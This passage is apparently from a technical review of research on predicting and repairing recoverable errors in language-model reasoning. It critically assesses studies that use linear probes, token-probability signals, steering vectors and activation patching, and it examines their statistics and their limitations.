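Removing the defective problems raised the gain to 0.065 and 0.083, mainly because the baselines got worse. Some grading defects may have been easy to recognise from the question, for instance when it asked for a yes or a no. If so, the baselines had partly learned which questions the grader misgrades. The removed problems may equally have included capability gaps that are easy to identify from the question. Subhnil and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

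The same method did much worse on the hidden states themselves. On the full data, it scored below the best baseline for both models. With the defective problems removed, it matched the best baseline for the 4B model and beat it by 0.02 for the 8B model. The researchers suspect that the width of the transcoder input accounts for part of its advantage, but they did not test a random encoding of the same width.

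These low scores are weak evidence about ordinary linear probes, because the method suits transcoders better than hidden states. The method set negative values to zero, summed the rest over the whole trace and kept only whether each sum was in the top tenth. For a transcoder entry that is usually zero, this records whether a feature was unusually active. Hidden-state entries are rarely zero and can carry information in either sign, so the same steps probably destroy much of that information. The sum also mixes the final answer with thousands of tokens of earlier reasoning. A plain logistic regression on the hidden state at the final answer could score higher or lower than 0.58 or 0.65.

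It is also unclear how much the classifier learns from the trace. None of the baselines uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt. For 971 of the 1,722 problems in the 4B data, the classifier saw a different trace from the one that determined the problem's label. It still predicted better than the baselines, which suggests that at least part of its signal comes from the problem rather than the trace.

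Kirin gives another reason for doubt. On the synthetic logic task, hidden states from early in the reasoning still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question. But once the baseline included difficulty, they added little when comparing answers to different questions, which is the only comparison possible with recoverability labels.

A signal about the problem may be enough to decide where to use computation. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied repeated runs of the same tasks by agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. A predictor based only on each task's failure rate had an AUROC of up to 0.945 over all runs but 0.5 among runs of the same task. When they replayed the runs with a fixed token budget, choosing which tasks to use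 it on worked better than stopping runs that seemed to be failing. Early stopping was worthwhile only with a monitor whose AUROC within tasks was roughly 0.84 to 0.93, and early monitors had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

The classifier of Subhnil and colleagues can guide such a choice only after the first trace is complete and someone knows it is wrong. If most of the signal comes from the question's text and difficulty, as the baseline scores of 0.62 to 0.67 suggest it might, waiting for the trace adds little.

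### Which of the probes are linear

None of the study's probes meets the definition of a linear probe at the final-answer position.

| Probe | Input | Training target | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe | Hidden states at one token per step | Right or wrong | Transformer |
| Second probe | The same | Outcome for right traces, rollout rates for wrong ones | Transformer |
| Third probe | The same | Rollout rates of recoverable traces | Transformer |
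| Failing-step probe | The same, plus the last step at every position | Location of the failing step | Transformer |
| Failure-type classifier | Transcoder values summed over the trace | Capability gap or single-step failure | Logistic regression on nonlinear features |

The method in the last row comes closest to a linear probe. Its final stage is linear, but the transcoder and the cutoff at the top tenth are not, so the score is not a weighted sum of the entries of any hidden state.

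A linear probe might also have worked in place of the transformer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compared several kinds of probe for predicting whether a shorter mathematical trace is right, using 100 problems and Qwen2.5-3B. The linear probes did as well as the nonlinear ones or better, but so few problems give a flexible probe little chance to show an advantage, and the label was again correctness. In the same paper, a probe trained on mathematics had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC, a set of school science questions, while probes trained on ARC reached 0.63 to 0.69. A linear probe that works for one subject may therefore need retraining for another.

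The failing-step probe was trained on hidden states from 22,877 wrong traces to predict both the location of the failing step and which of the three failure types occurred. Subhnil and colleagues report only how well it located the step, though its accuracy on failure types would be of interest here.

On that task, the probe scored no better on average than a rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. The probe came within two steps of the labelled step in 46.3 per cent of 2,289 traces, compared with 46.9 per cent for the rule. Averaging five versions of the probe beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training set-ups, so the hidden states may contain some information about the location. The researchers think the main obstacle is noise in the labels, which are based on 4 to 16 rollouts per prefix. A search that runs rollouts at selected steps came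 within two steps of the labelled step in 80 per cent of a smaller set of traces, but it used the same rollouts that had produced the labels.

### The missing test at the final answer

No published study appears to have trained a linear probe at the final-answer token of long reasoning traces to distinguish recoverable errors from unreached ones. The closest experiments each differ from this setup in at least one way.

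In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the hidden state at the end of the question to predict whether a model would solve the problem. They mixed problems from four competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and HMMT), balanced the solved and unsolved ones, and trained on 80 per cent of them. On the test problems, the classifiers were 97 to 99 per cent accurate for four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Solved problems near the boundary between the two classes took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as solved problems far from it.

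This figure is much more impressive than an AUROC of 0.67 or 0.72, but the task is easier. The classes are solved and unsolved problems, so separating them may mostly mean telling an easy AMC problem from a hard HMMT one. The researchers warn that the signal may partly reflect difficulty. The label is also based only on whether the final answer was right. Subhnil and colleagues point out that one failure under greedy decoding may be a capability gap, a single-step failure or a near miss.

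The distinction matters in practice because *Stop Before You Fail* cuts reasoning short when a classifier predicts failure, and the model then gives only a brief outline of an approach. Together with a method based on expressions of doubt in the trace, this reduced token use by 63 to 94 per cent while mostly preserving accuracy. Accuracy counts single answers, so it would not show how many of the abandoned problems the model could have solved on a second or third attempt.

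*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) used a label close to recoverability. It trained a linear probe to identify questions that a model answers correctly under resampling but gets wrong in extended reasoning. The probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 71.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These are a particular kind of recoverable error, defined by comparing extended reasoning with resampling. The result shows that some information about such errors is linearly accessible, but not that a probe can separate them from unreached errors at the final answer.

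The LessWrong post *fragile correctness cases of reasoning harming performance* tracks how a model's answer changes during its reasoning. Its linear probes are meant to detect when Gemma 4 12B has reached a right answer that it will later change to a wrong one, so that the software can stop the model in time. The training data cover 150 questions, split equally between those where the model loses a right answer, ends with a right answer or is wrong throughout. The model attempts each question ten times, with nine readings per attempt, taken from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through and always before the final answer. This gives 13,500 examples, but the effective sample size is closer to 150.

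*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* recovers correct answers by copying a hidden state into a direct-answer run. On average, 17 per cent of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28 per cent from Qwen 2.5 7B corrected the answer, but this doesn't show whether a new attempt would succeed. Sadeghi and Becker use the right kind of label, but only on factual questions and before the answer begins. Islah and colleagues predict which reasoning failures are fixable, but they use output probabilities rather than hidden states.

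The missing experiment could use existing traces. Subhnil and colleagues have published a dataset, and the 8B model alone produced almost 25,000 wrong traces in their study. An experimenter could take one wrong trace per problem, read the hidden state at the last answer token and fit a logistic regression to predict the success of fresh attempts from step 0. With as many problems as the 8B classifier used, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.013, small enough to detect a modest advantage over a probe at the end of the prompt. The experimenter would have to generate the fresh attempts, using the same token limit as the original traces and more than 16 attempts per problem. Leaving out yes-or-no and multiple-choice problems would keep lucky guesses from being counted as recoverable errors.

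## Predicting recoverable failures from output probabilities alone

A linear probe needs access to the model's weights. Token probabilities are easier to get, since some commercial services return them with the answer. If token probabilities separated recoverable from unreached errors as well as hidden states do, there would be little reason to train a probe. Two studies from 2026 use token probabilities to characterise failures, although neither uses labels that exactly match the distinction between recoverable and unreached errors.

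### Sorting failures by what fixes them

Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, sorted failures by the kind of intervention that rescues them. They trained Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on written reasoning traces, and another 1.7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. The models drew ten samples per problem at a temperature of 0.6 from GSM8K, CruxEval (predicting what a short program returns) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options). Counting each problem once per model, 1,423 problems had at least one wrong sample and results for these interventions:

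| Intervention | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Retry | Nothing, the model draws a new sample |
| Local temperature | Raises the temperature to 1.5 at one suspicious token |
| Targeted mixing | Mixes in the base model's predictions at the suspicious token |
| Random mixing | Does the same at a random token |
| Full mixing | Does the same at every token |

Mixing replaces each token's number z with

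z = 0.7 z(trained) + 0.3 z(base)

Suppose the trained model gives a wrong token a logit 1 higher than the right one, while the base model gives the right token a logit 3 higher than the wrong one. Mixing the models with weights of 0.7 for the trained model and 0.3 for the base model makes the wrong token's lead 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the right token ranks first. An appendix to the paper swaps these weights. Islah and colleagues argue that a retry can't fix such an error because temperature never changes the order of the tokens, but this is true only of greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.6, the trained model would still choose the right token over the wrong one 16 per cent of the time.

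To find suspicious tokens, the researchers compare the two models' probabilities for each token in the failed trace:

r = log p(trained) − log p(base)

J = max(0, (r − average r) / standard deviation of r)

The average and standard deviation cover the tokens the trained model could have chosen, weighted by its probabilities. Suppose there are two candidate tokens. The trained model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Then r is 1.10 for the first token and −0.69 for the second, so its average is 0.38 and its standard deviation is 0.88. J is 0.82 if the trace contains the first token and 0 if it contains the second.

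Three statistics, averaged over a problem's failed traces, decide which intervention to use.

| Statistic | Definition | Intervention if it is the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Share of tokens with J above 0 | Full mixing |
| Concentration | Highest J divided by average J | Targeted mixing |
| Room for change | Variance of the trained model's log-probabilities at the token with the highest J | Local temperature |

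The rule standardises each statistic over the failed problems and picks the highest, or uses random mixing if all three are below average. It has no weights to train. All three statistics require the base model, even the last, because the comparison selects the token at which it is measured.

### How much the rule predicts

Over all 1,423 problems, the rule's success rate per attempt was 37.3 per cent, about the same as the 37.2 per cent for retrying. The paper's main reported gain comes from 528 problems on which retrying worked at most half the time and at least one other intervention beat it by at least 5 percentage points. On these, the rule succeeded 28.5 per cent of the time and retrying 16.3 per cent.

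Selecting problems this way favours any alternative to retrying. Suppose all five interventions had a 30 per cent chance of success on every problem and each got one attempt. The selected problems would be those where the retry failed and at least one other intervention worked. Retrying would score 0 on them and a randomly chosen alternative 39 per cent, even though the interventions are equally good. The bias is smaller in practice because the real success rates mostly come from more than one attempt. Still, Islah and colleagues found that choosing at random among the three main alternatives gained 10.2 of the 12.2 points, so the statistics account for about 2 points (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.6). Users also can't tell in advance which problems belong to this group.

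The statistics didn't predict the best intervention for individual problems either. Among the 507 problems where one intervention clearly won, always guessing "retry" was right 50.5 per cent of the time, while a logistic regression on the three statistics was right 50.1 per cent of the time. Predicting from only the model and the dataset was right 54.4 per cent of the time. Concentration alone separated problems on which retrying won from the others with an AUROC of 0.69, which is the closest result to a test of recoverability. But these problems come from several models and datasets, so differences in difficulty could explain much of that separation.

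The same doubt applies to the four groups that Islah and colleagues sort the failures into. Three retries rescued 65 per cent of the problems in one group and 40 per cent in another. About 80 per cent of the latter group comes from the two smaller models on GPQA, so the grouping partly separates hard science questions from easier tasks. Spread and concentration also varied little between failed traces of the same problem, which suggests that they mostly reflect the problem, the dataset and the model rather than what went wrong in a particular attempt.

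The paper's abstract describes some failures as ones that "resist resampling regardless of budget", but its appendix contradicts this. With 64 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.8, two models solved 78 and 77 per cent of the CruxEval problems examined, compared with 65 and 71 per cent in three attempts with interventions chosen according to each problem's group. In the group supposed to resist resampling, 64 samples solved 12 of the first model's 17 problems. Islah and colleagues accept that their interventions save computation at a small budget but don't solve problems that resampling can't.

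The abstract also gives an accuracy of 84.3 per cent for distinguishing models trained on written traces from those trained by reinforcement learning. That figure does not measure how well recoverable errors can be identified.

According to the paper's title, failed traces reveal what is fixable "but not by reading them". The only comparison with reading is Self-Debug, in which the model explains its error in words and then revises its answer. On CruxEval, Self-Debug fixed 22 per cent of the 4-billion-parameter model's 49 failures, while targeted mixing fixed 57 per cent. With the smallest model, Self-Debug did better than targeted mixing on both CruxEval (60 against 42 per cent) and GSM8K (92 against 82 per cent). These results compare ways of repairing failures, but the title's claim is about predicting which failures can be repaired. Islah and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the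 text of the traces, so that claim is untested.

### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

The method in *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) needs only one trace per question and no base model. It distinguishes committed failure, in which the model settles early on a wrong path, from persistent uncertainty, which builds up throughout the trace. It measures five signals at every token. The last column gives each signal's value when the model has three candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

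| Signal | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Spread of the probabilities | 0.90 |
| Margin | Highest probability minus the second highest | 0.30 |
| Negative log-likelihood | −log of the highest probability | 0.51 |
| Nucleus size | Fewest tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9 | 2 |
| Near-ties | Share of candidates with at least 90 per cent of the highest probability | 1/3 |

The average and maximum of each signal over the first T tokens give ten features, which a logistic regression uses to predict whether the final answer is wrong. Thoria and colleagues repeat this for six values of T from 128 to 2,048 and for the full trace. Most of their analyses exclude everything after the answer. They score each predictor by PR-AUC, which is roughly the average share of real failures among the flagged traces as the cutoff for flagging is lowered. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal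 to the failure rate, so scores are not directly comparable between datasets with different failure rates.

Failures are called committed if the score peaks at an early T and then falls. For Gemma 4 31B on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the score was 0.430 with the first 256 tokens and 0.374 with the full trace. Failures are called persistently uncertain if the score is highest with the full trace. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, the score was 0.821 with the full trace and 0.060 lower with the first 128 tokens.

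Across 23 combinations of model and dataset, the difference between the best early score and the full-trace score had the predicted sign in 20. Four of the 23 are one model's results on MATH-500, split by difficulty. The 14 combinations labelled committed had to agree with the prediction, because the label requires a positive difference, so the count is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the nine persistent combinations, six had the predicted negative sign and three were within 0.003 of zero. The early score also tends to be too high because it is the best of several, just as a probe's score does when it comes from the best layer. The pooled gain for the committed combinations was only 0.013.

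An early peak doesn't prove that the model had settled on an answer. If the informative uncertainty comes in the first 400 tokens, averaging over 2,000 more tokens dilutes it, whether or not the model later reconsiders. The measurements may also depend on the set-up. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a preregistered reproduction of a related method, reports that the token budget, the rule for dividing traces into steps and the definition of the outcome each change what is measured.

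The main limitation for predicting recoverability is that the two modes describe a model's behavior on a whole dataset rather than individual failures. Gemma's failures on LiveCodeBench are therefore all labeled "committed", including any that a second sample would fix.

### A rule for skipping extra samples

Thoria and colleagues propose using the features to decide when a majority vote over 15 samples is worth the extra computation. The model writes one trace, the classifier estimates the trace's risk of failure, and the software skips the vote for the questions with the lowest risk.

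In a test on GPQA with Gemma 4 31B, whose failures there count as committed, the vote was wrong on 20 of 196 questions. The rule could skip the 30 per cent of questions with the lowest risk without skipping any of those 20, and at 45 per cent it skipped one. With Qwen3.5-9B, which is in the persistent class, the vote got 24 questions wrong. The rule skipped none of them at 20 per cent and two at 30 per cent. The features clearly carry information, since skipping 30 per cent of Gemma's questions at random would avoid all 20 failures less than once in a thousand tries. But the case for a different threshold in each mode rests on the two failures that the rule skipped with Qwen.

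The features had to exclude the text after the answer. When they included it, skipping 20 per cent of Gemma's questions meant missing 7 of the 20 failures.

On a skipped question, the user gets the single answer, and the test's reported figures don't count cases where that answer is wrong but the vote would have been right. The rule also predicts only whether an answer is correct, not whether more samples would fix a wrong one.

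In the same test, agreement over 15 samples predicted failure much better than the features of one trace, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 against 0.42. It did so in all three combinations tested, including the committed one, which casts doubt on the idea that agreement between samples fails for committed errors. Adding the features to agreement raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045, although the intervals for the separate gains include zero.

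### Entropy among wrong answers

*REWIND* (2026) comes closer to comparing recoverable failures with unrecoverable ones. In repeated samples on MATH-500, average token entropy was 0.371 in wrong answers and 0.177 in right ones, and it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.746. The paper then examined only the wrong answers, grouped by how many samples on the same question were right. It concludes that another attempt may be more likely to correct wrong answers with higher entropy.

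If so, high entropy suggests an error when all answers are compared, but a recoverable error when only errors are compared. A correctness predictor that relies on entropy would then rate unreached errors as more likely to be correct than recoverable ones.

Low entropy doesn't show that a model can't recover from an error. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) resampled from confident and uncertain passages in traces by two Qwen3 base models, using 20 mathematics problems per model. Failed traces could be recovered even from confident passages once the model departed from its most probable continuation.

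Token probabilities can also appear useless because of how a study scores them. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) reports that four predictors based on them had an F1 score of zero on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, and calls this a fundamental limitation. But F1 depends on a cutoff, and these predictors scored zero because they labelled every trace as correct at the chosen cutoff. They might still have ranked the traces usefully, as the margin between YES and NO did in experiments by Villuri and colleagues.

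### What each predictor costs

| Predictor | Added cost per question | Access needed | Information available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trace with token probabilities | Almost none | Token probabilities | How certain the model was at each token |
| Several traces | One trace each | Answers, and token probabilities for some methods | How the attempts differ |
| One trace with hidden states | Almost none | The model's weights | Whatever the classifier can read at the chosen token |

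Thoria and colleagues used the probabilities of the 200 most probable tokens from open models, but could get only 20 from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none from Claude. A model computes these probabilities from its last layer's hidden state, so at any one token the hidden state contains at least as much information as the probabilities. But a probe at the final answer uses the hidden state at a single token, while the ten features summarise probabilities across hundreds or thousands of tokens, so either method could do better.

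Islah and colleagues' method requires the most compute of those discussed here. They put the compute for applying their rule at 1.4 times that of a retry, but this excludes generating the failed samples that supply the statistics, up to ten per problem. The base model must also process each of those samples.

A trained predictor also needs labelled data, whether it uses hidden states or token probabilities. Labelling 2,000 questions with 16 samples each takes 32,000 traces, as many as drawing 16 samples for each of 2,000 new questions. Training a predictor to avoid resampling therefore saves compute only if it is used on many more questions than it was trained on.

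Extra samples take more compute, but whether they agree can help distinguish recoverable errors from inability, even before anyone grades them. Suppose a model's errors come equally from two kinds of question. On the recoverable kind, it gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and seven wrong answers 10 per cent each. On the unreached kind, it gives one wrong answer 80 per cent of the time and two other wrong answers 10 per cent each. The probability that two new samples agree is 0.3² + 7 × 0.1² = 0.16 on the recoverable kind and 0.8² + 2 × 0.1² = 0.66 on the unreached kind. If they disagree, the chance that the error is recoverable rises from 50 per cent to 0.84/(0.84 + 0.34), or 71 per cent. If they agree, it falls to 20 per cent.

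Used as a score, this single comparison has an AUROC of 0.75. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would predict less well but would not need the two extra samples. Unlike a probe, the samples can also supply the correct answer, and on recoverable errors at least one of them is right 51 per cent of the time. Agreement is a useful predictor here because the unreached errors mostly repeat. If the model guessed wildly on those questions, disagreement would be a much weaker sign that an error is recoverable.

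*BEACON* (2025) uses the spread of samples to decide when to stop. A separate model scores each sample, and sampling stops when another sample seems unlikely to improve the best score enough to justify the extra computation. In one example, which asks for a simple proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the first three attempts fail with similarly low scores, so sampling stops. In 5 per cent of cases, early wrong samples made the scores look more varied and delayed stopping.

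Neither Islah and colleagues nor Thoria and colleagues used hidden states, so neither study compares token probabilities with a linear probe at the final answer on the same labels. Sadeghi and Becker compared a probe with first-token entropy on PopQA errors, but before the answer began. Kirin compared token probabilities with hidden states on the same traces, with correctness as the label. On the synthetic logic task, the AUROC was 0.681 for token probabilities with question features, 0.683 for hidden states, and 0.734 for all three combined. On GSM8K, the figures were 0.620, 0.632 and 0.678. The 95 per cent interval for the gain from adding hidden states included zero on both tasks.

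## Attempts to repair wrong answers with the internal signal

A probe's score can show that a wrong answer is probably recoverable, but it doesn't contain the right answer. A signal is decodable if a probe can read it from the hidden states, and usable if acting on it produces more right answers. Several studies have tried to use the signal with less compute than resampling requires, either by changing the hidden states during a single attempt or by asking the model to reconsider. Most of these methods improved accuracy little or not at all, and the largest gains came from methods that used the answer key.

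### Medical questions that a model usually gets right

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, by Liu, tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The model answered 10,178 questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.8 and got about a third of the answers wrong. Liu labels a wrong trace "overthinking" if it is longer than 200 tokens and at least six of the ten answers to its question were right. More than 99 per cent of the wrong traces are that long, so the label depends almost entirely on the success rate. It therefore marks wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right, whether or not long reasoning caused the errors.

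These errors make up 31 per cent of the wrong traces. A second language model sorted most of the rest into factual errors and broken chains of reasoning. The first model's success rate on those questions was about 28 per cent, so many of them are recoverable too if one right sample is enough. On the test set, ten samples included at least one right answer for 94.2 per cent of questions. Ten blind guesses would do equally well with four options per question, so a minimum success rate is a more sensible criterion here than a single success.

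The linear probe used the last token of the complete trace to separate 2,000 overthinking errors from 4,000 other errors. Its accuracy was 71.6 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for always guessing "other". The abstract calls the 71.6 per cent balanced accuracy, but the detailed results give it as plain accuracy. The balanced accuracy was only 62.3 per cent, because the probe recognised 90 per cent of the other errors but just 34 per cent of the overthinking ones. Its AUROC was 0.672.

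A probe at the end of the prompt scored 54.4 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Liu compares this with 71.6 per cent and concludes that the signal arises while the model writes. The balanced figure of 62.3 per cent is a fairer comparison, which cuts the gap from 17 points to 8. The smaller gap is still some evidence that the trace adds information a linear probe can't read from the prompt.

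### Steering towards the right answer

Liu then tried to turn these errors into right answers by steering. The basic steering vector is the average hidden state of right traces minus the average for one type of error, scaled to length 1:

v = (average right − average wrong) / ‖average right − average wrong‖

During generation, the software adds αv to the hidden state at a chosen layer. At α = 1.5, the length of the added vector was about 17 per cent of the hidden state's. The 29 configurations also included the probe's weights, several layers at once, vectors taken from the end of the prompt, and combinations of up to five directions. Nearly all ran on the full test set of 1,273 questions at a temperature of 0.1. The table shows the main results and three related interventions.

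| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Vector matched to the type of error | −0.2 |
| The same at three layers | +0.2 |
| The same at five layers | −1.6 |
| Vectors from the end of the prompt | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| One vector shared by all types of error | −12.1 |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Erasing a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 |
| Learned nonlinear change | +2.8 |

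None of the gains from steering was statistically clear. The vectors were strong enough to change between 38 and 56 per cent of the answers in the conditions that Liu examined in detail. But steering with the shared and overthinking vectors made two to four right answers wrong for every wrong answer it corrected. Steering with a vector for refusing requests did work, so a software fault is an unlikely explanation. Nine configurations on Qwen2.5-7B changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction.

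The test could still have missed a modest benefit. Overthinking errors made up about 10.5 per cent of sampled answers, so a method that corrected a fifth of them and did no harm would add about 2 points. The 95 per cent interval for the first row of the table runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points, which includes a gain of that size. Liu argues that 29 results near zero would be almost impossible if the true effect were 2.5 points. That calculation treats the configurations as independent tests, but they share most of their questions and many of their vectors are similar.

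### Overlap and erasure

Liu ran two further tests to find out why steering failed. In the first, Liu found that about 88 per cent of the overthinking vector lies along a direction that is common to all types of error and separates right traces from wrong ones. The refusal vector has almost no such overlap. Liu infers that the overthinking signal is entangled with the computation that produces answers, so changing one disturbs the other.

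The second test erases the direction instead of adding to it:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

Here d is the overthinking direction, scaled to length 1, and erasing it removes the part of h that lies along d. For example, if h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Erasing the direction at layer 16 turned 177 right answers wrong and 131 wrong answers right, which lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Erasing a random direction instead changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 across ten directions. The 3.6-point loss is about two standard deviations from that average, but ten directions is a small sample. A variant that adjusts for the spread within each class lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The abstract attributes the erasure to LEACE, a published method, but according to a footnote, the full LEACE formula has not been tested.

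A simpler explanation fits the overlap equally well. Overthinking errors come from questions that the model usually gets right, so their hidden states may lie closer to those of correct answers. The difference between the average hidden states of overthinking errors and factual errors involves no correct answers, yet it had a cosine of 0.86 with the direction from wrong to correct answers (a cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way). The probe may therefore measure how close the model is to being correct, with no separate "overthinking" feature for steering to remove. Liu accepts that the erasure result is also consistent with correct reasoning depending on the erased direction.

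The learned nonlinear change in the table comes from a small neural network trained to move the hidden states of wrong answers towards those of right ones. It corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 right answers wrong. The p-value was 0.025, which is weak evidence given that several dozen interventions were tried. A majority vote over ten samples did much better, raising accuracy by 7.4 points to 72.7 per cent.

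The hidden states were more useful for deciding when to abstain, for which Liu trained an ordinary correctness probe. Its AUROC was 0.716 on held-out traces sampled at a temperature of 0.8, but only 0.610 on the test set at 0.1. The best of five baselines that also use a single attempt scored 0.569. Asking the model to state its confidence scored 0.635, although that changes the prompt. When the model abstained on the 40 per cent of questions with the lowest probe scores, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3 per cent. Like steering towards "I don't know" on PopQA, this avoids some wrong answers but does not correct them.

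### A diagnostic signal

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses a much stronger probe and reaches a similar result. The linear probe predicts correctness from the last token of a mathematical trace. On 200 new problems, it had an AUROC of 0.956 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.737 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.852 for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For the 3B model, agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.823, and stated confidence had one of 0.674.

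The researchers steered with the probe's weights, scaled to length 1 and written here as u:

h′ = h − α(h·u)u

At α = 1 this removes the component along u, and at α = 8 it reverses that component and makes it seven times as large. Across five values of α, accuracy changed by −6 to +4 points. Both extremes came from α = 8, which lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 53 to 47 per cent and raised the 7B model's from 60 to 64. The paper gives no margins of error for these changes.

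The probe was also poor at choosing among samples. With 12 samples per problem from the 3B model, the probe's choice was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a random sample and 75 per cent for a majority vote. At least one sample was right on 88 per cent of the problems. For the 7B model, the probe did slightly worse than random choice. Much of the probe's AUROC of 0.956 probably comes from recognising hard problems, as Bulut found for a probe early in the trace. If the score mostly reflected the quality of individual attempts, the probe should have chosen better.

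Asking the models to revise their answers achieved even less. With the answer key used to select only the wrong answers for revision, accuracy rose by just 1 point for each model. The 3B model had got 40 per cent of the problems wrong, so this was a net correction of about one error in 40. Resampling could recover many of the errors that revision did not, since three fresh samples included a right answer on 73 per cent of the problems, compared with 60 per cent for the greedy answer alone.

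In a final experiment, the researchers took problems that the model sometimes solved and copied hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt. Replacing the hidden states lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65 to 35 per cent, and using an equal blend of the original and copied states lowered it to zero. The paper concludes that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can help detect errors but not correct them.

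That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Hidden states from another trace may not fit the text the model has already written, so copying them could ruin an attempt even if they carried the solution. A probe's weights can also be a poor guide to the direction that changes behaviour, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness and sentiment. In the same tests, subtracting the probe's direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent, which the paper doesn't discuss. These percentages are consistent with 5 and 7 correct answers out of 15, which is too few problems to support either side. The failed interventions show that these edits don't repair reasoning, but other signals about errors have causal effects. For example, restoring the hidden state just after an answer recovered much of Gemma's ability to judge that answer.

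### Copying hidden states into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, report far better results from activation patching. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B twice on each of 1,319 GSM8K questions, with greedy decoding. In the first run, the model reasoned step by step, and they saved every generated token's hidden state at every other layer. In the second run, the prompt asked for only the final number. Just before the model began to answer, they replaced the last prompt token's hidden state with one saved state from the same layer. They repeated this for every saved state and counted a question as recovered if at least one patch led to the right answer.

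| Questions answered correctly | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| With a direct answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| With at least one patch | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The six questions that patching failed to recover for Llama were all among the 211 that its reasoning had answered wrongly, so patching recovered 97 per cent of those 211. One recovered question asks how long 720 grams of food will last three cats that each eat 60 grams twice a day. Llama's original reasoning left out the number of cats and gave an answer of six days. After the researchers copied in the hidden state of the word "need" from early in that reasoning, the model included all three cats and answered two days.

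### How many patches each question gets

The recovery rates depend heavily on the number of patches. A Llama trace on GSM8K has about 170 tokens, which across 16 layers gives roughly 2,700 patches per question. If each patch independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed on 93 per cent of questions (1 − 0.999^2700). Neighbouring tokens and layers have similar hidden states, so luck inflates the real rate by less than this. Even so, the 99.5 per cent figure resembles pass@k with a very large k, and identifying the successful patch requires the answer key. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, six ordinary samples were enough to solve 92 to 95 per cent of GSM8K questions.

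The success rate of a single patch is more informative. It averaged 12.6 per cent across Llama's wrong traces, with a median of 8.1 per cent. Picking a patch at random, without the answer key, would therefore usually produce another wrong answer.

To test whether the content of a patch matters, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions and changed their direction while keeping their length:

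h′ = ‖h‖ (αu + √(1 − α²) r)

Here u is the original direction, r is a random direction perpendicular to it, and α is the cosine between the old and new vectors. The share of patches that still worked fell from 82.5 per cent at α = 0.75 to 33.3 per cent at 0.25 and 20.7 per cent at zero, where the direction is entirely random. The content of an individual patch therefore clearly matters. But the control includes only patches that had already succeeded, and it doesn't give the random vectors 2,700 attempts per question. It therefore doesn't measure how many questions at least one random vector would recover, which is the figure to compare with 99.5 per cent.

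It is also unclear what a successful patch transfers. After a Llama patch, answers were right 62.5 per cent of the time when the model wrote out full reasoning, but 10.8 per cent when it gave only a short final answer. Patches from early in the trace worked best. When the model had room to write, the single best position and layer in the first quarter of the trace recovered 80 per cent of the questions, close to the 84.6 per cent that the model solves by ordinary reasoning. Most of the calculation still lies ahead at that point, so an early patch may mainly override the instruction to answer directly and make the model reason through the problem again. Recovery would then show that a new attempt can succeed, but not that the failed trace contained the solution.

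### Predicting which patches work

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a follow-up by two of the same researchers, extended the patching to 25 tasks with 9,120 questions. They trained a linear probe for each task to predict whether a hidden state would recover the answer if copied into the direct run. On held-out questions, the mean AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, ranging from 0.52 to 0.93 across both models. Since early patches succeed more often, they also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position in their traces. These had mean AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains little of the result.

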